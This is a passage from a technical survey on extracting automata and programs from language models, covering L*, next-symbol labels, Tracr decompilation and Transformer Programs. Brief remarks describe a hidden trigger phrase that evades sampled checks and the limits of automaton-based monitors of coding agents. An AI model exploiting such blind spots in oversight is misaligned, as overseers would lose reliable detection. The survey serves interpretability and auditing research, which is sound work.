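Let n be the number of states in the smallest correct DFA, k the number of symbols and m the length of the longest counterexample. Every counterexample adds at least one state, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries. In Angluin's original version, every prefix of a counterexample becomes a row of the table, so the table can grow to about nm prefixes, each with k extensions, and up to n suffixes. Filling it takes on the order of kmn² membership queries.

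Later versions look for a single position in a counterexample x where the hypothesis goes wrong. For each way of cutting x in two, the learner replaces the front part with the short prefix that represents the state the hypothesis reaches after reading it, then runs the model on that prefix followed by the back part. If the front part is empty, the result is the model's answer on x. If the back part is empty, it is the hypothesis's answer. These answers differ because x is a counterexample, so the result must change at some cut in between, and the learner uses that cut to find a new state and a new suffix.

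Trying the cuts one by one takes at most m queries, the bound that Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) use in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*. Binary search, which Rivest and Schapire introduced in 1993, takes about log₂ m, so processing a counterexample of 1,000 tokens takes about ten queries. The total with binary search is on the order of kn² + n log m queries.

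A large alphabet still greatly increases the number of strings the learner has to test. To find the successors of ten states over GPT-2's vocabulary, it has to examine 10 × 50,257 = 502,570 extended prefixes and run the model on each one once per distinguishing suffix. With yes-or-no answers, telling ten states apart takes at least four suffixes and may take nine, so the learner needs about 2 million to 4.5 million strings. With a two-symbol alphabet, the same ten states need only 20 strings per suffix.

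Better bookkeeping can't avoid this if the automaton may have any set of transitions. The transition table has 502,570 entries, each with ten possible values. In the worst case, each yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the remaining candidates, so the learner needs about 502,570 × log₂ 10 ≈ 1.67 million answers.

Language models return more information than a yes or no. One pass of a causal transformer over a string gives the next-token probabilities after every prefix, so a pass over 1,000 tokens can check up to 1,000 transitions if those probabilities are enough to tell the states apart. Omit-Zero also skips tokens with probability zero. If a rule keeps only the 50 most likely tokens, ten states have just 500 successors to look up.

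### Long contexts and the number of states

Context length matters mainly through its effect on n. If a model's output depends only on the last c tokens, the model is trivially finite-state, because each possible content of the window can be treated as a state. For GPT-2 this gives about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ states. With a bounded window, the set of strings a large language model can generate is always regular, although Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that it may not be. Regularity does not help if the automaton is too large to write down.

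Many of these states may merge, since a model can ignore most of its context. But some very simple functions allow almost no merging. One example is the language of binary strings whose 20th symbol from the end is a 1. Any two different strings of length 20 differ at some position, and appending the same suffix of the right length to both moves that position to the 20th place from the end. Exactly one of the resulting strings is then in the language. All 2²⁰ strings of length 20 must therefore lead to different states, and the smallest DFA has 1,048,576 states.

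In RASP the same function takes one line:

```
aggregate(select(indices, indices - 19, ==), tokens)
```

At the last position, this returns the symbol 20 places from the end. A transformer can do the same with a single attention head that looks back a fixed distance. The DFA is so large because the string could end at any step, so it must always store the last 20 symbols, whereas the transformer can attend to any earlier symbol directly. Each further symbol of distance doubles the number of states, so a window of 1,024 tokens is a much bigger obstacle than a vocabulary of 50,257.

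### Counterexamples that are hard to find

All these bounds assume that the learner gets a counterexample whenever its hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a model accepts a binary string only if it ends with a certain password of 20 symbols. The correct DFA has just 21 states. L* starts with a single state that rejects everything, and it can't improve this hypothesis until it gets a string that ends with the password.

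A random string of 20 or more symbols has about a one in a million chance of ending with the password. A sampled equivalence query with 369 strings, as in the earlier example, has about a one in 2,800 chance of finding a counterexample. Breadth-first search is reliable but slow, because it has to check all 1,048,575 strings of up to 19 symbols before it reaches those of length 20. With GPT-2's vocabulary, even a three-token password has 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible values.

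Bhattamishra and colleagues use this family of languages to prove that membership queries alone cannot identify DFAs in polynomial time. If the model rejects a string of 1,000 symbols and all its prefixes, this rules out at most 941 passwords of 60 symbols. There are 2⁶⁰ such passwords, so in the worst case the learner needs more than 10¹⁵ queries to find an automaton with 61 states.

### What the permitted next symbols reveal

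A language model also shows which symbols may come next. The paper by Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade and a shorter, earlier one, *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025), examine how much this helps a learner. In both, the learner sees only strings from the language, each with the labels used in character prediction. After every prefix, these labels mark which symbols may follow and whether the string may end, so a string of N symbols has (k + 1)(N + 1) labels.

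A language model gives practically every token a probability above zero, so labeling tokens as permitted or not requires a sampling rule that discards unlikely ones. A token counts as permitted if the rule keeps it. The learner's target is the set of strings the model can generate under this rule, which Bhattamishra and colleagues call the model's truncated support.

Positive examples without labels cannot always identify the target language. If the target contains only strings of 1s, every example is also consistent with an automaton that accepts all strings. Labels remove the ambiguity by marking 0 as forbidden after each prefix. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that, for any non-empty regular language, a DFA that recognizes a different language gets at least one label wrong on some string in the target language.

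The only difficult case is a string z that the DFA accepts but that is not in the language. If some continuation of z is in the language, that continuation is a valid example, and the DFA mislabels its prefix z. If no continuation is in the language, some symbol in z is the first after which the string can no longer be completed. The prefix before that symbol still has a valid completion, and in the completed string the label for that symbol shows the error. Since there are only finitely many DFAs with at most n states, finitely many labelled strings are enough to identify the right one.

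For some languages, the labels greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. If the target contains exactly one binary string of length N, a learner using ordinary membership queries may have to try 2ᴺ − 1 strings. With labels it needs at most N + 1 queries, because each query reveals the next correct symbol.

In general, though, finding the DFA remains computationally hard. The proof takes any automaton A for strings of length N and builds a new one that reads one more symbol. For any string u of length N, the new automaton always accepts u followed by 1, and accepts u followed by 0 only if A accepts u. Before position N, the labels always permit both symbols and never permit the string to end. After N symbols, 1 is always permitted, and 0 is permitted exactly when A accepts u. Predicting whether 0 is permitted at that point is the original problem of learning A from accept-or-reject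 examples, which Kearns and Valiant showed in 1994 is as hard as breaking cryptographic schemes such as RSA. The construction adds at most N + 1 states, so an efficient learner that uses these labels would also solve the original problem efficiently.

The result doesn't depend on the form of the surrogate, so it also rules out efficient learning with a neural network. In a footnote, Bhattamishra and colleagues withdraw the claim in their 2023 workshop paper that learning from these labels was possible in polynomial time.

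### Random automata are easier, in theory

Automata that hide a cryptographic problem are unusual. Cheng (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, studies automata with two symbols and n states, where each transition leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. The learner cannot make queries and sees only random strings of a fixed length, each labeled accept or reject. Cheng gives an algorithm that, for nearly all such automata, predicts the labels of new random strings of the same length in time polynomial in n, the string length and the required accuracy.

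To separate hidden states, the learner needs information about how two continuations behave from the same state, but each string contains only one continuation. Cheng's method takes two sets of strings that share a stretch of symbols and then continue differently. After the shared stretch, some pairs of strings from the two sets are in the same state and others are not. Making the shared stretch one symbol longer slightly reduces the proportion of pairs in different states. By comparing the average labels for both lengths, the learner can cancel out those pairs.

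Cheng proves that the starting state matters for a long time, so we can't avoid all this by looking only at the last few symbols of a string. After n random symbols, about 37 per cent of strings still lead from two given starting states to different states.

Cheng's bound on the number of samples is polynomial, but in a basic version of the algorithm for strings of length n, it grows as n to the power 573,722. At n = 10, that power is a 1 followed by 573,722 zeros. The exponent comes from one choice of settings, and a small numerical check suggests that the cancellation works much sooner. For automata with 64 states, the median error fell from 8.77 with a shared stretch of three symbols to 0.000016 with 40. But Cheng calculated these errors from the known automata, not from samples, so they do not show how many strings a learner would need.

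The assumptions also fit language models badly. In a language with strict rules, nearly all long random strings are invalid, so a learned automaton can predict random strings accurately and still be wrong about valid ones. The theorem shows that the cryptographic examples are not typical of all automata, but it may not apply to the automaton behind a trained model, which is not random.

### Letting the model complete the string

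Bhattamishra and colleagues get past their own hardness result by allowing another kind of query. A language model can continue any prefix it is given, so the learner may ask it for a completion. Their algorithm, $L^*_{\text{nsp}}$, works like this:

1. It samples a set of strings from the model and records the labels for every prefix.
2. It builds a closed table with membership queries, as in L*, and reads off a hypothesis.
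3. It looks for a label on which the hypothesis is wrong. If there is none, it stops.
4. It turns the wrong label into an ordinary counterexample, extracts a new state and a new suffix from it, and goes back to step 2.

Step 4 depends on the kind of mistake. If the hypothesis is wrong about whether a prefix is in the language, that prefix is the counterexample. If the hypothesis permits a symbol that the model forbids, the learner follows the hypothesis from there to an accepting state, which gives a string that the hypothesis accepts and the model rejects. If the model permits a symbol that the hypothesis forbids, a valid completion exists, but the learner may have no efficient way to find it, as with the password, so it uses the model to generate one.

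If the truncated support is regular, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest generated string. With high probability, the resulting DFA gets every label right on all but a small share of the strings the model generates. It never has more states than the smallest correct DFA, because each state has a suffix that separates it from the others. A large DFA therefore reflects the model and its sampling rule rather than the search.

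The guarantee covers only what the model tends to generate. Suppose a model follows a simple rule except after a certain trigger phrase, which it almost never produces itself. A DFA that captures only the simple rule meets the guarantee, although a user could type the phrase at any time.

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight-layer transformers trained on 11 regular languages. The sampling rule excluded every symbol less than 5 per cent as probable as the most probable one. The hardest language has four types of brackets nested at most three deep, and its correct DFA has 86 states. The algorithm recovered an average of 37 states from ten sampled strings and 85.6 from 100. From 1,000 strings, it recovered all 86 in each of ten trials. Almost 99 per cent of the corrections came from completions the model generated.

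With only accept-or-reject labels, L* did not recover the three bracket languages used to compare the two methods, even from 1,000 strings. About 99.5 per cent of the samples were valid, so they rarely contradicted a hypothesis that accepted too many strings.

### Finding errors that sampling misses

The most useful result concerns a transformer trained on parity (here, strings with an odd number of 1s). It looked well trained because all 1,000 strings it generated were correct, but some of the labels along the way were wrong. From these labels, the algorithm extracted a DFA with 26 states instead of two, in under ten seconds. Bhattamishra and colleagues then searched for strings on which this DFA and the correct one disagree. They found 1,000 in 16 seconds, and the transformer misclassified 987 of them. For example, it accepts a 14-symbol string with two 1s separated by nine 0s.

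This improves on Adriaensen and Maene's Parity runs, two of which returned the correct machine for transformers that failed on long strings. But the new method can also miss a transformer's errors. With ten or 100 sampled strings, every trial returned the correct two-state DFA even though the transformer was flawed. With 1,000 strings, the averages imply that seven of the ten trials found an error.

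Bhattamishra and colleagues also applied the algorithm to two language models from Meta that read bytes instead of tokens, with one and seven billion parameters. The prompt described a regular language and gave a few examples. They restricted generation to the language's two symbols and a line break, which marked the end, and sampled from the most likely symbols up to a total probability of 0.9. The algorithm learnt from 100 strings per language.

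In the table, "match" is the share of 1,000 new strings from the model on which a DFA gets every label right. The second figure in each pair is the match for the language's correct DFA.

| Language | Correct DFA | 1B model: states | 1B model: match | 7B model: states | 7B model: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 repeated | 3 states | 10 | 100% / 0% | 3 | 100% / 100% |
| no 000 | 4 states | 7 | 99.5% / 0% | 35 | 99.6% / 0% |
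| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 states | 61 | 99.8% / 72.1% | 128 | 96.4% / 76.6% |
| odd number of 1s | 2 states | 31 | 99.2% / 0% | 39 | 98.1% / 2.7% |
| one bracket type, depth at most 4 | 6 states | 53 | 94.0% / 22.9% | 99 | 97.8% / 73.3% |

The extracted DFAs are clearly faithful to what the models generate. The zeros make the models look worse than they are. In the first row, the DFA extracted from the smaller model differs from the correct one on only two strings. But a string fails if even one label is wrong, so a wrong label on a prefix that all strings share, such as the empty prefix, makes every string fail.

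The DFAs also made it possible to compare the two models. On brackets, the smaller model was wrong on all of the 50 shortest strings where the two DFAs disagree. It tended to leave brackets open but did not seem to close too many. The larger model was more often too strict. In the third language, for example, it left out the valid string 00000.

The DFAs predicted errors less reliably for brackets. Of the first 500 strings they flagged as errors, the models got 83 to 85 per cent wrong, compared with more than 91 per cent for the other languages. Bhattamishra and colleagues attribute this to length, since most of the bracket strings used for learning had fewer than 20 symbols and many of the predicted errors were longer. When they raised the total probability in the sampling rule from 0.9 to 0.95, the number of wrong strings for the smaller model in the first row rose from two to over 500.

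The method failed when a second type of bracket was added. Fewer than 30 per cent of the larger model's generated strings were then valid, compared with over 90 per cent before. The algorithm passed 1,000 states without finding a DFA that fitted its sample, and an intermediate DFA with about 384 states matched only 64 per cent of new strings. Poorly trained small transformers caused the same problem, and some extractions had not finished after a day.

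Filling the table is the slow part. With 1,000 states, 1,000 suffixes and two symbols, the table has up to three million cells. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it would have about 50 billion, and filling them would take more than a year and a half at 1,000 queries per second. All of these experiments avoided that problem by using tiny alphabets.

### Grouping the symbols

Most tokens in a large vocabulary probably behave alike in any given state. A symbolic automaton uses this by labelling each transition with a condition, such as "any number below 100", instead of a single symbol. Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2021), in *Inferring Symbolic Automata*, mention that such automata are useful for the Unicode alphabet, which has over a million symbols. They measure an automaton's size by the number of states, the number of transitions per state and the length of the longest condition, so the alphabet's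 size doesn't count directly.

The savings can be very large if the symbols have a natural order and every condition is an interval. Suppose each of ten states divides 50,257 ordered symbols into three intervals. Once the learner knows one symbol from each interval, it can find each of the two boundaries by binary search in about 16 steps. All ten states then need about 320 strings per suffix instead of 502,570. The learner may still miss a very narrow interval, and here too it relies on the equivalence query to find it.

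Fisman and colleagues prove that symbolic automata over ordered alphabets of this kind are efficiently identifiable from a characteristic sample. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) defines this as a labelled sample that leads a given learner to the target language, even after one adds more correctly labelled strings.

But the tokens of a language model have no useful order. Conditions could instead combine yes-or-no properties of each token, such as whether it starts with a space or is a verb. Fisman and colleagues show that automata with conditions of this type cannot be learned efficiently from membership and equivalence queries alone. They believe this is the first negative result on learning symbolic automata from queries. The large savings for ordered symbols therefore do not extend to the case that seems most like a vocabulary.

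Another option is to fix the groups in advance. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this for networks that read real numbers, where the alphabet is infinite. They divide the possible inputs into finitely many classes, build a tree from recorded runs, and merge states whose hidden vectors point in similar directions. They tested the method on versions of the Tomita languages in which any number from 0 to 10 stands for one symbol and any negative number down to −10 stands for the other. The extracted automata had one to four states and agreed completely with the networks.

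This is less surprising than it may seem for an infinite alphabet, because dividing the alphabet at zero reduces each task to one with two symbols. If the classes are too coarse, two runs may look identical but end in different answers. The method can detect such a conflict in its data, but someone then has to supply a finer division. It also relies on the hidden vectors of a recurrent network, and transformers have no exact equivalent.

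### Asking a model about a task

The alphabet also shrinks if the symbols are events in a task. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) uses a robot that moves over coloured tiles. The robot must avoid lava, reach a charging tile and, if it gets wet, dry off before charging. The alphabet has four symbols, one for each colour, so a ten-state automaton would have only 40 transitions.

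A language model receives a description of the task and answers questions such as whether the sequence blue, green, yellow is a positive example. It may reason first, but it must end with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The learner finds two small DFAs that fit all the answers so far, asks about a sequence on which they differ, and repeats this until it reaches its question limit. Expert demonstrations can fill gaps in the description. If the description omits the rule about drying off, for example, a demonstration in which the robot detours to a drying tile suggests the rule.

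Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that the language model's reasoning often expressed uncertainty before it gave a made-up answer. Allowing the model to answer "unsure" greatly improved the results. When they asked it to write a complete DFA instead, the output looked almost random.

The resulting DFA describes the task, not how the model generates text. It is also an imperfect surrogate for the model's answers, because the prompt grows with every question and contains the earlier answers, so the same question might get a different answer if asked earlier or later. The method stores each answer and never repeats a question, which keeps the data consistent but hides any such instability. The learner also has to find the smallest DFAs that fit a set of answers, an NP-hard problem that L* avoids. In practice, solvers can do this for small automata, which one would expect from a short list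 of rules.

### Automata from agent logs

Cho and colleagues build their automata from existing logs, so they don't need to ask any questions. Each state stands for the most recent action, so the number of states depends on how finely one describes the actions. The automaton for the airline tasks in tau2-bench has 18 states, while one for a customer service agent has six because it records little more than who is acting.

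This makes construction very cheap. The automaton is complete once every transition has appeared in the logs at least once. If there are r possible transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least p, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs are enough with probability 1 − δ. For 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 693 runs. All twelve automata took less than a second to build. RPNI, a classic algorithm that merges states only where the data allow it, had 6,506 states on the airline logs when it reached its time limit of 120 seconds.

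When Cho and colleagues gave the small automata to a language model as context, it predicted an agent's next step better than with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that collects typical workflows from successful runs. It did better on all eight datasets they compared, and the difference was significant on six. They also used an automaton to monitor coding agents during a run, and it ranked runs that later failed as more suspicious than successful ones.

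The drawback is that the automaton's state records only the last action. For example, an agent may be required to verify a customer's identity before it issues a refund. If the agent looks up a booking just before the refund, the automaton is in the same state whether or not the check took place, so it cannot distinguish a permitted refund from a forbidden one. In effect it is a table of which action can follow which. It does impose some order, since it rejected at least 99.9 per cent of real logs whose steps Cho and colleagues had shuffled. But most rules that matter for safety probably refer to more than one step.

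### Spreading weight over several states

An automaton that can be in several states at once can recognize the same language as the million-state DFA from earlier in this section with 21 states. It stays in state 0 whatever it reads, and each 1 also starts a new path at state 1. That path moves one state further with each later symbol and counts only if it reaches state 20 exactly when the string ends. A string has one such path if its 20th symbol from the end is a 1, and none otherwise. A weighted automaton can count these paths with 21 × 21 matrices, so the Hankel matrix of this function has rank at most 21.

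Hidden Markov models use the same idea for probabilities. A hidden Markov model moves at random between h hidden states and produces a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. It is a weighted automaton with h states, and one can fit it to text sampled from a language model without a query for each pair of state and token. With 4,096 hidden states and GPT-2's vocabulary, the hidden Markov model has about 17 million transition probabilities and 206 million token probabilities, which a computer can handle but are far too many for a person to read. Fitting to samples also provides no counterexamples, so the surrogate may be wrong about anything the language model rarely writes.

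Low-rank approximations also have limits, as copying shows. Suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then repeats them. Take the block of its Hankel matrix whose rows are all possible first halves and whose columns are all possible second halves. Each entry is 2⁻²⁰ if the two halves are equal and zero otherwise, so the block has rank 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Its singular values are all equal, so the best approximation of rank 1,000 captures less than 0.1 per cent of the sum of squared entries. A transformer can copy the bits with just one attention head that looks back 20 positions. Language models often copy names and phrases from their context, and a low-rank surrogate must lose much of that ability.

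## Programs recovered from compiled and specially constrained transformers

Some functions that require a DFA with more than a million states can be written in one line of RASP. Short programs are therefore attractive surrogates for transformers, but they are hard to check. Nobody knows which program, if any, an ordinary trained transformer implements, so researchers can compare a recovered program only with the model's outputs. Some avoid this problem by building a transformer from a known program. Others train a transformer whose architecture permits only computations that translate directly into code.

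### Compiling a program into weights

The compiler *Tracr*, by Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. One of its examples computes, at every position, what fraction of the symbols so far are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the string "xacx" the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

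1. It draws the program as a graph, with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each node can produce. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed.
3. It translates each node separately into a feed-forward block or an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
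6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled example's residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, including a constant and a marker for the start of the string, one holds `is_x`, and one holds `frac_prevs`. A feed-forward layer computes `is_x`, and the next attention layer averages it to get `frac_prevs`. The attention layer before these two and the feed-forward layer after them do nothing.

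Real attention weights are never exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before converting them to weights. The selected positions then share nearly all the weight equally. The start marker provides a default for rows that select nothing. It also lets an attention head count the selected positions, much as RASP computes `length`. When the head selects w positions besides the marker, the marker gets a weight of 1/(1 + w), and the next feed-forward layer can calculate w from that weight.

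### Training a network to read the program back

Compiled transformers are useful as training data because the program each one implements is already known. The blog post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* explains that a network that learns to describe transformers needs tens of thousands of labelled examples. Nobody can label trained transformers automatically, since that is the task the network is supposed to learn, so it is much easier to write the programs first and compile them.

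Baker (2023) set out to map weights back to code in *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis at Cambridge. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues also trained networks that generate RASP code from Tracr models, and others that detect trojans (hidden malicious behaviours) in image models.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 pairs of programs and their compiled weights. Their generator starts with `tokens` and `indices`, repeatedly applies a randomly chosen operation to earlier results, and stops when everything has fed into a single output. They discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly. The remaining programs have 5 to 12 lines. The decompiler is a transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, that takes in the weight matrices one by one and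 writes the program piece by piece.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, they gave it the true program up to the current point and let it predict only the next piece. In the other, it had to continue from its own output:

| Share of outputs that | Given the true program so far | Continuing its own output |
|---|---|---|
| are identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
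| compile | 60% | 91% |
| behave like the original program | 41% | 73% |

Only the right-hand column measures decompilation, because in practice nobody has the true program to supply. In the paper's abstract, the figure for identical programs comes from the left column and the figure for equivalent programs from the right.

The decompiler got 27 per cent of programs wrong. About a third of these did not compile, and the rest compiled but computed something else. Most mistakes were small. In the easier test, about 85 per cent of the outputs had at least 90 per cent of their pieces right, and none fell below 68 per cent.

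Nearly half of all output programs differed from the original but behaved the same way. In one pair, one program takes the absolute value of a variable, while the other replaces negative values with zero. The variable is a count, which is never negative, so the programs always agree. Tracr turns such a line into a lookup table over the possible values, so both programs should compile to the same weights. No decompiler could then tell which program the researchers had started from, so none could be expected to recover the identical program 100 per cent of the time.

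Repetition among the programs may explain part of the 73 per cent. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as another program on 1,000 test inputs, and about 5 per cent were exact duplicates. The test programs came from the same generator, so many probably behave like a program the decompiler had seen in training. A useful baseline would be a decompiler that ignores the weights and always returns the most common function, but Thurnherr and Riesen do not report one.

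### Why compiled weights are an easy case

Compiled weights are mostly zeros arranged in regular patterns, while gradient descent produces dense matrices with no obvious structure. This difference matters even if two models compute exactly the same thing. If one rotates the residual stream of a compiled model and adjusts all the matrices that read from or write to it, the model's outputs stay the same, but a variable that had its own dimension is now spread over many. A decompiler that relies on the position of non-zero entries would then fail, and Thurnherr and Riesen tested only unrotated weights. Even without such a rotation, there is no reason to expect a trained model's variables to line up with single dimensions.

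Compressed Tracr models have been suggested as a step towards realistic weights. "Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" had already reported compression experiments, which froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to learn a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program that computes the fraction of x's worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

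The compressed model of a sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The original stores each symbol's target position by setting one of several dimensions to 1, while the compressed model appears to store it as a single number, even though the training penalised any departure from the original layer outputs. If compressed models are used to train a decompiler, the source program may therefore be the wrong label for some of them.

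Scale is another obstacle. The best decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers it decompiles. At that ratio, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would need a decompiler with more than 100 billion. The training set would also need programs that resemble what GPT-2 does, which nobody can write. Thurnherr and Riesen say that a person may need minutes to work out what even one of the short programs here computes.

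### Transformers that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, learn the program by gradient descent but restrict the transformer so that a script can translate it into Python. In their Transformer Programs, the residual stream is a list of named variables that starts with only the token and the position. Each attention head or feed-forward module appends a new variable instead of adding its output to the existing numbers, so the variables stay separate.

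Most variables are categorical, taking one of k values. The main type of attention head chooses three variables as its query, key and value. Its rule assigns exactly one key value to each query value. The head then attends to the nearest position with that key value, or to the start marker if there is none, and copies the value variable from there. This is stricter than RASP's `select`. A single head cannot express "less than", for example, because one query value would have to match several key values.

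Another type of head counts matching positions. Each feed-forward module reads two variables and acts as a lookup table, with k² entries if both are categorical.

Gradient descent makes small changes, but a head cannot switch slightly from one variable to another. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability distribution over the options for each choice. At every step they sample from these distributions with Gumbel-Softmax, which returns a blend of the options instead of a single one. They lower the temperature, which controls how strong the blending is, from 3.0 to 0.01 during training, so by the end nearly all the weight is on one option. They then fix the most probable option for each choice, and the script writes every head as a list of if-statements.

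By construction, the Python program always gives the same answer as this final, discrete network, so any loss of accuracy must come from the restrictions or the training.

A small example shows how to read the extracted rules. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. If that letter has occurred before, the model must return the number that followed it. The transformer has two layers with one head each, and on a1b2b2a it computes the following:

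| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Copied by the first head | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The first head's rule matches positions with positions. Position 2 attends to position 1, position 3 to position 2 and so on, so the head copies the previous token. The second head's rule contains the branch

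```
if token in {"a"}:
    return attn_1_output == "a"
```

The token at position 7 is a, so the head attends to position 2, where the first head copied an a. The head then copies the token at position 2, which is 1, the correct answer. If the letter is new, no position matches and the head attends to the start marker instead.

The code also shows that the first head mistakenly attends from position 9 to position 0 instead of position 8. This never causes an error, because position 9 always holds a letter and the second head needs the previous token only at numbers. No test of the model's outputs could therefore have revealed the mistake.

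### Accuracy on single symbols and on whole answers

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. The inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for brackets. They reported accuracy per output token, which can look good even if most answers contain a mistake. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated the experiment with 2,160 models, added two addition tasks, and also measured how often the whole answer was right. The table gives the best models in per cent. The line counts are from the original study, after the removal of unnecessary code:

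| Task | Tokens, 2023 | Lines of code | Tokens, 2026 | Whole answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol's occurrences (histogram) | 100.0 | 160 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 635 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | 99.79 | 713 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30 | 892 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09 | 733 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Count symbols with equal frequency (double histogram) | 98.40 | 423 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
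| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.69 | 666 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Add numbers of one or two digits | – | – | 75.12 | 2.73 |
| Add, with letters marking digit positions | – | – | 91.52 | 39.66 |

The models in the upper rows handle short inputs well, but ordinary transformers did better on most of the original tasks. The gap widened with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. With a vocabulary of 16 symbols and inputs of up to 16 tokens, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case.

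On real text, Transformer Programs did about as well as small ordinary transformers. They reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 76.1 at marking names of people, places and organisations in news articles, compared with 70.5 for the ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common label. They also came within three points of ordinary transformers on four text classification data sets. But on three of these, both models were within about two points of a classifier that ignores word order, so the results show little about what the attention heads can learn.

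Friedman and colleagues blame the training method for most of the failures, because for many tasks they can write a correct Transformer Program by hand that training does not find. They tested this on reversal with 16 symbols and inputs of up to 16 tokens. From a random start, a two-layer model got only about 24 per cent of tokens right. When they set the attention rules and the choice of input variables by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9 per cent in two of three runs and 80.8 per cent in the other. When they set all of these by hand except the second head's choice of variables, accuracy fell to between 14 and 20 per cent. They conclude that a single randomly initialised attention component is enough to make training fail. Their results are less uniform, since accuracy was still 99.1, 83.9 and 78.2 per cent with a random matching rule in the first head.

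Training can also go wrong while the choices become discrete. At one point in one of Lee and colleagues' addition runs, the network with blended choices got 90.5 per cent of answers right, while the program extracted then got only 14.2 per cent of the answers' digit sequences right. Continued training with falling temperature helped, but the run still ended at 56.1 per cent. On the double histogram task, five runs with improved training data all passed 99.89 per cent with blended choices, but only one kept 100 per cent in its final program.

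Adaptive Transformer Programs, which Lai-Dang, Kang and Son published in 2025, change the attention modules and make the transition to discrete choices smoother. Lee and colleagues built their own version and tested it on frequency ranking, where it averaged 65.0 per cent of tokens correct, compared with 81.8 per cent for the standard method. This poor result comes from a single task and a reimplementation, so it doesn't settle whether the original version works better.

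### What the code helps to find out

The histogram task is the best case for readable models. One of Lee and colleagues' programs had a perfect score on its test set, but a search with a logic solver found that it fails on seven copies of the symbol 4, where it outputs six at every position. The code shows that the head counts the seven copies correctly, but the program has no output label for seven because no training example had that answer.

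Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven symbols. It failed on 42 of them, each with six or seven copies of one symbol. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn at random from this set would miss all 42 about 78 per cent of the time. After the researchers added training examples with large counts, five new models answered every input correctly. The code helped them diagnose the failure, but the exhaustive test requires only the models' outputs and would work on any small network.

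For frequency ranking, the code was much less useful. One program has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feed-forward modules. On the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should return 4, 3, 1 but returns 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second symbol of the answer through the final classifier, which adds up a score for each possible answer:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
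| Everything except one count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The number of 4s in the input | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The count is correct, but the classifier's weight for it moves the right answer from slightly ahead to well behind, which explains one error. Although Lee and colleagues could read every line of the program, they did not recover the algorithm it uses to rank symbols.

Even an accurate program, with each step made explicit in Python, may not contain an algorithm in the usual sense. Friedman and colleagues looked at a sorting program of about 300 lines that was over 99 per cent accurate. One of its heads checks for a 1 at early output positions and for a 4 at later ones. If it finds the symbol, the classifier raises that symbol's score at that position. The program combines many such rules of thumb, whereas Weiss and colleagues' hand-written RASP solution needs only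 two layers with one head each.

### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for shorter programs. Their Discrete Transformer works with ordinary numbers instead of categories. Its residual stream is a list of numbers, and each module appends one more. Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another. Small feed-forward networks, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic, and the output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the list. Training again samples from blended choices, with the temperature falling from 10.0 to 0.1.

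The extraction treats the two kinds of module differently:

- For each attention head, Zhang, Bi and colleagues test two hypotheses on validation data. The head may always copy from a fixed distance back, or it may copy the largest or smallest number within a window. They accept a hypothesis if the head follows the pattern often enough, and treat heads that follow neither as noise.
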